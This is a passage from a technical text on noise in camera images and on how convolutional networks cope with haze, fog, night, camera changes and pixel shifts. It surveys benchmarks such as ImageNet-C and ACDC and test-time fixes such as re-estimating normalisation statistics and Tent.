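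σ²(y) = β₁y + β₂

where y is the true brightness from 0 to 1. With β₁ = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.0001, the noise is 3.6 grey levels in a dark area at y = 0.1 and 8.1 in a bright one at y = 0.9. A denoiser set to one strength between these would smooth away detail in the dark area and leave noise in the bright one. The camera then interpolates colours and adjusts contrast, which spreads the noise across neighbouring pixels and colour channels. A network that has learned to recognise noise by its independence from pixel to pixel can mistake the resulting blotches for texture.

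Plötz and Roth photographed 50 scenes with four cameras, including a phone. They took each scene twice, once at high sensitivity with a short exposure and once at low sensitivity with a long one, which gave an almost noise-free reference. After correcting for small shifts and changes in light, they compared two learned methods with BM3D, a classical method that finds similar patches in an image and filters them together. One learned method, MLP, is a fully connected network that works on patches. The other, TNRD, applies learned filters in several steps. Both had trained on Gaussian noise. The table gives the PSNR in decibels:

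| denoiser applied to | noisy image | BM3D | TNRD | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw sensor values | 39.39 | 46.63 | 44.98 | 42.70 |
| raw values with the noise made roughly Gaussian | 39.39 | 47.14 | 45.69 | 45.70 |
| finished colour image | 29.98 | 34.61 | 29.92 | 34.14 |

BM3D outperformed the two learned methods in every comparison, although earlier tests on synthetic noise had suggested that newer methods were better. On finished colour images, TNRD did no better than leaving the noise in.

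Part of this comes from the strength of the noise rather than its type. The weakest noise that MLP had trained on was σ = 10, while the noise in the raw photographs averaged about σ = 2.74. TNRD is a fairer test because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions that covered the range of strengths in the photographs, but even in the second row it was 1.45 dB behind BM3D, which means about 40% more squared error. Making the noise roughly Gaussian before denoising improved MLP's result by 3 dB with no change to its weights.

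K-SVD, an older method, beat BM3D on the finished images, reaching 36.55 dB. *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017) soon reported a network trained on synthetic noise that beat BM3D on the Darmstadt photographs. Poor transfer from Gaussian noise is therefore common among learned denoisers, but not inevitable.

### Training on realistic noise

Real noisy photographs make a large difference to training. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) studied networks that learn from pairs of noisy images of the same scene, with no clean reference. It tested them on SIDD, a set of smartphone photographs whose noisy versions averaged 23.66 dB, equivalent to an error of about 17 grey levels:

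| method | gain on SIDD |
|---|---|
| BM3D | 1.2 dB |
| networks trained on Gaussian noise | 0.8 to 3.7 dB |
| networks trained on real noisy pairs | 9.4 to 11.0 dB |

The training sets also showed different scenes, so the networks differed in more than the noise they were trained on. The networks trained on real noise also failed to transfer to synthetic noise. On Gaussian noise of σ = 50, they did 5.4 to 6.8 dB worse than those trained on synthetic noise, and one of them left the images worse than before denoising.

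Training on real noise instead of synthetic noise does not help every method. Noise2Void, which learns from single noisy images, gained 5.9 dB on SIDD after training on synthetic noise but only 1.8 dB after training on real noise. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and assumes that the noise in one pixel is unrelated to the noise in the others, but camera processing correlates the noise in nearby pixels.

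Some researchers still train on Gaussian noise but try to make the network generalise better. *IDF* (2025) trains on a single noise strength, σ = 15, and tests on other synthetic noise and on real photographs. It argues that large networks such as Restormer overfit to the noise pattern in their training images. *InDeed* (2025) splits an image into components. Without retraining, it beat two rival methods on 23 of 24 measures across SIDD and another set of real photographs. It also notes that a competitor trained at σ = 15 had an advantage on SIDD, where the noise has about that strength. A denoiser may therefore appear to generalise only because the new noise is as strong as the noise it was trained on. *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) instead changes the noise to suit the denoiser, because Gaussian denoisers fail on many other kinds of noise, such as periodic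 noise.

Others generate realistic noise, since clean references are hard to collect for every camera. *GuidNoise* (2025) needs only one pair of noisy and clean images from the target camera and copies that noise onto other clean photographs. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026) fits a separate noise model to each combination of camera and sensitivity setting. To test the noise's realism, PGNM trains the same denoiser once on real pairs and once on synthetic pairs, then compares the two on real photographs. This is a better test than looking at the noise, but with only one training run per noise source, small differences may be due to chance.

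The variety of synthetic noise matters as well as its realism. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) compared denoisers trained on one, two or four generated noisy versions of each clean image patch. Using more versions hardly changed the results on photographs similar to the training set but improved them on outside datasets.

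## Testing the unchanged network in new weather, light and cameras

An unchanged network keeps filters and biases tuned to the brightness and contrast of its training images. A unit can therefore fail in new conditions even though its filter is still correct.

### How haze hides an edge

Haze weakens the light from a scene and adds scattered light of its own. If the haze is uniform, the camera records

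I = tJ + (1 − t)A

where J is the brightness of the scene, t is the share of its light that gets through and A is the brightness of the haze. Suppose t is 0.3 and A is 200. In the Sobel example, the dark side of the step changes from 50 to 15 + 140 = 155, and the bright side from 150 to 45 + 140 = 185. The step shrinks from 100 grey levels to 30.

The filter's weights sum to zero, so the 140 levels of added light cancel, but the weighted sum still falls from 400 to 120. Adding the bias of −200 gives −80, which the rectifier turns into 0. The filter is as good an edge detector as before, but later layers now receive the same value from this edge as from a blank wall.

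Stronger edges survive this haze, but the filter's output falls by a larger proportion than the light does. A step of 200 levels gives an output of 600 in clear air and 40 in the haze, or 7% of the original, although the haze lets through 30% of the light. Diagonal edges disappear in thinner haze than vertical ones. For a border between grey levels of 50 and 150, a diagonal edge disappears from the feature map when t falls to two thirds, and a vertical edge when t falls to a half. Real fog also lets through less light from more distant objects, so their edges disappear first.

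Noise creates false edges. If every pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of √12 · σ, because the squares of the Sobel weights add up to 12. At σ = 30 this is 104, and about 3% of positions on a blank wall give a positive output. With a bias of −100, the filter would detect the hazy edge again, with an output of 20, but about 17% of positions on the wall would also give a positive output at the same noise level.

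Blur spreads a step over several pixels. Averaging over five pixels makes the row rise through 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The filter compares pixels only two columns apart, so the weighted sum is 4 × 40 = 160 and the output is 0. A change of resolution can remove the filter's response to a whole texture. Stripes two pixels wide (50, 50, 150, 150) produce clear responses. If a coarser camera makes them one pixel wide (50, 150, 50, 150), the columns on either side of the centre always match, and the filter gives 0 everywhere.

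### Setting up the test

A test for such failures has five steps:

1. List the conditions the network will meet and choose several severities of each. Even at the worst severity, a person should still be able to name the object.
2. Fix the whole network, including its biases, stored normalisation statistics and decision thresholds.
3. Hold the labels fixed. An altered copy of a labelled photograph keeps its label. For real weather, a second photograph of the same scene on a clear day helps people to label what the weather hides.
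4. Report the result for each condition and severity separately, next to the result on clean images.
5. Repeat the test with real photographs of the same conditions, and check whether the simulated versions led to the right conclusion.

Severity numbers are only a rough guide to a corruption's effect. *SwordBench* (2026) left out the highest of the five usual severities because the damage often hid the object. In its tests of CLIP, accuracy fell noticeably from severity 3 with Gaussian noise, but only from severity 4 with shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light.

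Researchers can't set the strength of real weather, so it is hard to repeat a comparison at matched severity. For this reason, *FogDrive* (2026) provides synthetic driving scenes with graded levels of fog.

### ImageNet-C and later benchmarks

ImageNet-C comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, each at five severities. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, simulated weather such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as pixelation. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

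CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The mean over all 15, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A second measure subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Suppose a newer network misclassifies 24% of clean images and 60% of foggy ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 44% and 79%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/79 = 76%, but its relative error, which compares the increases from clean to foggy images, is 36/35 = 103%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but its error rate rises slightly more from clean images to foggy ones.

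Hendrycks and Dietterich found that from AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error from 100 to 76.7, but relative robustness did not improve and may even have declined. ResNet-50's corruption error ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur, with 66 for fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, because it is meant to measure how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

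Scores have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) lists ImageNet-C errors of 19.6 for its own model, 22.7 for PEcore, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. All four are large transformers that stayed frozen while a linear classifier learned ImageNet's classes from their output. They also received larger images than ResNet-50 usually does. Their training sets were far bigger than ImageNet and probably included many foggy, blurred and noisy photographs, so these corruptions may have been familiar.

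CNNs differ widely among themselves. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested nine architectures on corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters and scaled the errors so that VGG-16 scores 1:

| network | corruption error |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.75 |
| Swin (a transformer) | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet | 0.91 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.10 |
| RegNet | 1.25 |
| ShuffleNet | 1.55 |
| MnasNet | 1.85 |

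CNNs were both the most and the least robust models, so convolution alone does not determine robustness. ShuffleNet and MnasNet, two designs for small devices, classified more than 97% of clean characters correctly, so their clean accuracy did not indicate their poor robustness.

Newer test sets use other corruptions, so good results on the original 15 may not carry over. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small transformers at the highest severity. They averaged 50% and 47% accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar and about 42% and 41% on ImageNet-3DCC. With bit errors in the image data, they reached 16% and 17%. Both networks discarded or merged parts of the image to save computation, which may have lowered their accuracy.

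### Gains on noise and losses on fog

An average over corruptions can hide losses on individual ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained some of these losses in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes across large areas and high frequencies carry fine detail and much of the sharpness of edges.

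To find out which frequencies disturb a network, they added one wave U(i, j) at a time to each test image X:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

Here r is randomly 1 or −1, and v is the strength of the wave. Plotting the error rate for every wave gives a heat map of the network's sensitivity. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on images with added Gaussian noise was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

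Corruptions also have their own frequencies. If C(X) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the high-frequency share of the damage is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

This share is large for noise and small for fog and low contrast, which change whole regions. The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50s on clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs. Two of them have a fixed filter in front that removes either fine detail or gradual changes from the image.

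| test images | ordinary training | training with Gaussian noise | fine detail removed | gradual changes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% |

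Training with noise improved the average by 6.5 points and accuracy on noisy images by 25, but it reduced accuracy in fog by 10 points. Choosing a network by its average would therefore have led to the wrong choice for a foggy road. The results with the two filters support the explanation. Removing gradual changes helped with fog and low contrast, much as the Sobel weights cancel the light that haze adds.

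Frequency alone does not explain how well a network handles fog. Yin and colleagues made noise with the same average strength as simulated fog at each frequency and trained a network for CIFAR-10 on it. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training. They suggest that low frequencies are hard to ignore because they hold most of the content of natural images. Another possible reason, based on the haze calculation, is that the training never included weakened edges, since fog reduces the contrast of real edges but added noise does not.

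### When an image moves by one pixel

A network's output can change when the camera moves very slightly, even if the weather and light stay the same. This happens because pooling or a stride above 1 discards some positions in the feature map. Convolution itself only moves the feature map along with the image.

A coarse grid cannot represent detail finer than its own spacing, and such detail shows up as a false, coarser pattern. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates it with a short row of numbers. In this version, 200 is the Sobel unit's response to an edge, and the row continues from its right end to its left:

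| step | original position | moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| feature map | 0, 0, 200, 200, 0, 0, 200, 200 | 0, 200, 200, 0, 0, 200, 200, 0 |
| ordinary max pooling in windows of two | 0, 200, 0, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| maximum of two neighbours at every position | 0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200, 0 |
| the same after blurring | 100, 150, 200, 150, 100, 150, 200, 150 | 150, 200, 150, 100, 150, 200, 150, 100 |
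| every second value | 100, 200, 100, 200 | 150, 150, 150, 150 |

Ordinary pooling produces either an alternating row or a uniform one, depending on the pattern's position. Zhang adds low-pass filtering, taking the maximum at every position and then blurring the result with the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 before discarding every second value. The two outputs then differ by at most 50 instead of 200.

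Zhang found that feature maps in a VGG network moved exactly with the image up to the first downsampling step. After that step, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further downsampling step doubled that number. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the final accuracy of VGG-based networks, which peaks when the shift is a multiple of the pooling stride and drops in between.

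On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave the same answer for two shifted versions of a photograph 89.2% of the time. Adding a five-pixel blur before most of its downsampling steps raised this consistency to 91.3% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers instead improved consistency by only 0.6 points. The added blur also reduced the mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.4 to 73.4 and the error rate in simulated fog from 54.6% to 51.8%, but it did not help with motion-blurred images.

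Training on shifted images only partly replaces blurring. On CIFAR-10, it raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 96.6%, and adding the strongest blur raised it to 98.8%. That blur made the network about 12% slower. Zhang trained every network with the blur in place, so these results do not show the effect of adding it to a trained network. To save computation, Zhang left out the blur at ResNet-50's first strided convolution, so the earliest layer could still cause aliasing.

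Another method, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which positions to keep based on the responses, so those positions move with the image. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) recommends combining it with slight blurring to improve accuracy.

Transformers can have the same problem. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the transformer XCiT-Small kept its answer after 91.4% of random whole-pixel shifts and 89.8% of half-pixel shifts. Adaptive sampling raised these figures to 100% and 94.0%, and a redesign to prevent aliasing raised them to 99.5% and 99.4%. Both versions stayed within a percentage point of the original accuracy. The half-pixel test is closer to real use, since camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) attributes part of the problem to transformers' fixed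 grid of patches. Its method keeps the trained network and combines the network's results over several grid positions.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

For real weather, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected 4,006 driving images in Switzerland, about a quarter each from fog, night, rain and snow. A network has to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. The score for each class is its intersection over union:

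IoU = correct pixels / (correct + missed + falsely marked pixels)

With 80 correct, 20 missed and 20 falsely marked pixels, this is 80/120 = 67%. The mean over all classes is the mIoU.

Annotators first labelled whatever they could recognise in the bad-weather image. They then used the video and a clear-weather image of the same place to label areas they were unsure about. The labels therefore include barely visible objects, so even a perfect network might not reach 100%.

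The table gives the mIoU of two CNNs. Cityscapes is a set of street scenes in clear daylight, and the other training images come from ACDC.

| network | training images | fog | night | rain | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet | all four conditions | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | fog only | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
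| DeepLabv3+ | night only | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | rain only | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepLabv3+ | snow only | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| DeepLabv3+ | all four conditions | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |

The unchanged HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 35.3 on ACDC as a whole. Training on ACDC raised its ACDC score to 75.0. A single HRNet trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so the network had enough capacity for all the conditions. HRNet ranked fourth among the five networks tested unchanged. The older RefineNet scored higher, at 43.7, but HRNet did better once both were trained on ACDC, so rank after full training was a poor guide to rank in unfamiliar weather.

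Weather accounts for only part of the drop. ACDC's images were also taken on different roads from those in Cityscapes, with a GoPro that was mounted behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow. A DeepLabv3+ trained only on ACDC's night images scored 13 points higher in fog than one trained on Cityscapes, although fog and darkness have little in common. The shared camera and region may explain much of that gain.

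*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) comes closer to separating these causes. Its baseline network was trained on Cityscapes and then on clear-weather images from ACDC, so the training data included the camera and the region but no bad weather. The baseline's scores, inferred from the published improvements over it, were about 79 mIoU in clear weather, 58 at night, and 80 on average over fog, rain and snow. Adding synthetic bad-weather training images raised the night score only to 60.5. The baseline is a much newer network than HRNet, and mIoU is only roughly comparable between sets of different scenes. Still, the result suggests that darkness is now harder than fog or snow, and that the 2021 figures overstate the effect of weather alone.

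The scores for individual classes are consistent with a loss of texture and contrast. For DeepLabv3+ networks trained and tested in the same condition, road and pavement had their lowest scores in snow, which makes the two surfaces look alike. Cars, whose outlines stay visible, scored 90.4 in both snow and rain. People, riders and bicycles had their lowest scores in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues think this is because such objects are small when far away, and fog further reduces their contrast. Traffic signs scored 54.4 at night and at least 71.7 in the other conditions.

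In later work on ACDC, scores still vary with conditions. In *LiDSeg* (2026), fast CNNs scored about 76 in fog, 72 to 74 in snow and 69 to 70 in rain. One encoder trained for all the conditions scored up to 12 points higher at night than networks trained for a single condition. The newer WeatherProof dataset pairs clear images with images of nearly the same scene in real bad weather, so the same labels apply to both. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) reports an mIoU of 0.69 on WeatherProof after training on clear images alone and 0.79 after training on both clear and bad-weather images.

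### New cameras and camera settings

A camera changes an image before any software can corrupt it. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again. They varied the sensor's sensitivity, the shutter speed, the aperture and the room lights, which produced 202,000 images called ImageNet-ES. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 of the pictures:

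| network | original files | automatic exposure | average of 27 manual settings | best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 54 points with automatic exposure and by six at the best camera setting. Automatic exposure is designed to produce images that look good to people, but some of the images that worked best for the networks looked too bright to people. EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, did about as well at its best setting as DINOv2-g did with automatic exposure, although DINOv2-g has about 200 times as many parameters.

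The accuracy at the best setting is optimistic, because Baek and colleagues chose that setting by its accuracy on the test images. A glowing screen in a dark room may also be unusually hard for automatic exposure, although turning on the lights raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 4 points. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen does not reflect light as real objects do. A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), added 192,000 images. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these show printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, which is closer to ordinary use.

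The processing that turns raw sensor values into a finished picture matters too. *UniISP* (2026) trained such processing for object detection in dim light and tested it on images from a Nikon camera. With processing learned on Nikon images, detection scored 38.4 mAP, a measure of how well a network finds and classifies objects. With processing learned on Sony images, it scored 32.1. *UniISP* calls this reasonable transfer between sensors, but using the raw values directly scored 2.1 points higher than the Sony processing.

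A network trained on one phone's photographs can also perform poorly on another's. In *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a network trained to enhance photographs from an OPPO phone reached only 20.63 dB on iPhone images, an error of about 24 grey levels. Brief retraining on 60 iPhone images reduced the error to about 14 levels.

### From simulated to real conditions

Simulated corruptions are cheap, so it matters whether they lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on both. They used severity 3 for the simulations, because severity 1 is too weak and severity 5 too strong. The table shows how closely the networks' simulated and real scores rose and fell together:

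| simulated condition | real condition in ACDC | correlation |
|---|---|---|
| average of 15 corruptions | all four conditions | 0.76 |
| snow | snow | 0.87 |
| frost | fog | 0.68 |
| fog | fog | 0.35 |
| brightness | night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulations are generally reliable for comparing networks, though not for every condition. Simulated snow gave nearly the same ranking as real snow, even though the two look different to people. Simulated fog predicted the ranking in real fog poorly, and simulated frost predicted it better. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption lightens an image.

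A high correlation also doesn't show how large a loss will be. If three networks score 60, 65 and 70 in a simulation and 30, 35 and 40 on a real road, the correlation is perfect, but the simulation overstates every score by 30 points. An engineer can therefore use simulated snow to shortlist networks but needs photographs of real snow to measure how well the chosen one works. For fog and night, the engineer needs real images to make the shortlist as well.

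Improving a network's score on simulations does not necessarily improve it on real images. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on both ImageNet-C and their own photographs:

| fine-tuning | accuracy on ImageNet-C | accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| crops and flips | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| the same, with simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| the same, with two stronger digital methods | 57.4% | 49.1% |
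| crops and flips, with real camera variations | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| all of these | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The two stronger methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gained almost 6 points on simulated corruptions and lost about 1 on real camera changes. The loss is small enough to be chance, but the gain showed no sign of carrying over. However, another ResNet-50 in the same study, also trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 61.4% over the 27 manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary network. Baek and colleagues list a larger training set for that ResNet-50, so the additional images may account for some or all of its advantage.

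## Repairing early features after a shift

In the haze example, the Sobel filter still gave a weighted sum of 120 at the edge. The output was 0 only because the unit's bias suited clear air, so a repair may not need new filters. An engineer's options depend on what is available in the new environment. The simplest remedies need only unlabelled images, others need a few labelled images, and the most demanding need a new training run.

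### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Many CNNs have a batch normalisation step between a convolution and its rectifier. For each feature map it computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is the filter's weighted sum, μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. Suppose the Sobel filter's weighted sums have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 200 in clear air, and training has set γ to 200 and β to −200. The edge, with a weighted sum of 400, then gives 200 · 400/200 − 200 = 200, as in the original example.

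Haze that lets through 30% of the light shrinks every weighted sum to 30% of its original value, so with the old standard deviation σ, the filter outputs 0 at the edge. The standard deviation in the haze is only 60. Dividing the edge's weighted sum of 120 by this new value gives an output of 200 · 120/60 − 200 = 200, which restores the response to the edge without changing any weights.

The division also enlarges noise. Sensor noise arises after the haze has weakened the light, so the haze does not shrink it, and dividing by 60 instead of 200 amplifies it about 3.3 times. Strong noise also widens the measured spread, which undoes part of the repair. In the table, the output at the edge leaves out the noise at that position:

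| image | pixel noise, in grey levels | σ in use | output at the edge | false edges on a blank wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| haze, old statistics | 0 | 200 | 0 | none |
| haze, new statistics | 0 | 60 | 200 | none |
| haze, new statistics | 5 | 62 | 184 | almost none |
| haze, old statistics | 30 | 200 | 0 | 3% of positions |
| haze, new statistics | 30 | 120 | 0 | 12% of positions |

At the highest noise level, the new statistics fail to restore the edge and produce four times as many false ones.

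Real fog causes another problem because it removes more contrast from distant objects than from nearby ones. Suppose the nearby half of the image keeps 90% of its contrast and the distant half keeps 10%. The standard deviation σ over the whole feature map is then 128. A single σ per map cannot correct both halves, so a nearby edge gives 362 instead of 200, and a distant one still gives 0.

### How much re-estimation gains

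Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured the effect on ImageNet-C. The procedure is short:

1. Collect unlabelled images from one condition and shuffle them, so that no single class dominates.
2. Run them through the network and compute a new mean and variance for every feature map.
3. If there are fewer than about 32 images, blend the new values with the old ones.

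The blend is

μ̄ = (N · μ_old + n · μ_new)/(N + n)

and the variance follows the same rule. Here n is the number of new images, and N says how many images the old statistics should count for. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for small samples, and no blending at all with 100 or more images. Blending protects against a bad estimate but weakens the repair. With N = 16 and n = 8, the standard deviation in the haze example comes to 167, and the edge still gives 0.

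The table shows the mean corruption error (mCE) of ResNet-50s with different training. Lower is better:

| training | old statistics | statistics from 8 images | statistics from thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| painted photographs | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

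Even one image lowered the ordinary network's mCE, to 71.4, as long as the old statistics were blended with the new ones. Most of the remaining gain came with the first 32 to 64 images. All 25 standard architectures in the study improved, often by about 10 points. The method needs one pass over the new images, with no labels or training.

If haze or noise had destroyed what the early filters detect, rescaling their responses could not have helped this much. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on.

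Re-estimation has limits. When the researchers mixed all the corruptions and severities, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because no single set of statistics fitted the mixture. The method did not improve results on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong. It also stopped helping after very large pretraining. A network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Some networks store no statistics to re-estimate. Group normalisation, for example, computes its means and variances from each image. A ResNet-50 of that kind scored 72.4, better than the unrepaired network but worse than the repaired one.

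Re-estimation can raise accuracy on average but lower it in mild conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on average, but by 26 points for noise and fewer than 5 for weather. In six or seven of the combinations, the repaired network did worse than the original, including at the two lightest levels of fog and under slight changes in brightness and contrast. The original network was already at least 90% accurate in those cases, so it had little room to improve, and a less exact estimate could reduce its accuracy.

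Without labels, an engineer can't measure such a loss directly, but the distance between the old and new statistics gives a rough warning. Schneider and colleagues found that the error rises with this distance. When they fitted the relation on the same type of corruption, it predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points, but when they fitted it on a related type, the predictions were off by 5 to 15 points.

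### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and also adjust γ and β while the network is in use:

1. For each incoming batch, compute μ and σ from that batch alone.
2. Predict the classes and compute the average entropy, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c.
3. Move every γ and β one small step in the direction that lowers H, and leave all other weights alone.
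4. Use the new values on the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40%, and 0.33 for 90% and 10%. Lowering entropy makes the network more confident in whichever class was already ahead. This helps if that class is usually correct and does damage otherwise.

On ImageNet-C, Tent's average error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimation alone. Both are plain error rates, not scaled by AlexNet's errors. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues took a network trained to label street scenes from a video game and ran it on the real streets of Cityscapes. Its mIoU was 28.8 without adaptation, 31.4 with re-estimated statistics and 35.8 with Tent. Tent needs one additional backward pass per image and adjusts less than 1% of the network's parameters.

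Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers. Most of the network's initial answers were wrong, so its confidence was probably a poor guide. Tent also did not improve results on new photographs collected to match ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on which networks make more errors than on the original test sets.

### One image at a time

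Tent needs batches for two reasons. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class, and a small batch gives poor estimates of μ and σ. Even a large batch gives misleading estimates if most of its images show the same class, because the statistics then reflect that class more than the weather. This can happen when a fixed camera films one queue of lorries for ten minutes.

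*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) examines these failures. Networks with group or layer normalisation, which do not depend on the batch, were more stable than those with batch normalisation, but they could still collapse under Tent at the highest severity. Some test images produced very large gradients, which can push the network into giving the same few answers for every image.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) show in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that this was still a problem in October 2026. When Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to one image at a time, it ended at 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption but 1.5% on fog. EATA, which skips images with uncertain predictions, reached 45.6% on fog. Several more recent methods collapsed in some of 100 repeated runs on the fog images, and the worst of them collapsed in two thirds of the runs.

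Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, reached 59.0% on fog and never collapsed in the 100 runs. Before it sees any test images, it uses the frozen classifier to compute where each class's features should lie. It then learns only from images whose features already fall near the point for their predicted class. It also stores one image per class and reclassifies these images periodically. If the predictions start to concentrate on a few classes, it restores the original network. This safeguard is worth adding to any method, because a collapse can be detected from the distribution of predictions without labels.

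Adaptation in large, well-mixed batches is much safer. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent through 256 consecutive batches, changing the corruption every 32 batches, and found no collapse. But Tent beat plain re-estimation by only about one point on average in their main test, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Their version of EATA differed from re-estimation by less than a tenth of a point, apparently because its filter left so few images to learn from. Gains this small don't justify using a network that keeps changing after its last safety test.

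### Retraining one block with a few labels

With some labelled images from the new environment, an engineer can retrain part of the network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, asked which part it should be. They divided each network into three or four blocks of layers and a final layer, retrained one of these at a time while freezing the rest, and used held-out images from the new environment to choose the best:

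| shift | no retraining | all layers | best single part | which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | first block |
| corrupted ImageNet | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | first block |
| same classes, different subtypes (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | middle block |
| CIFAR-10 with its labels in reverse order | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | last layer |
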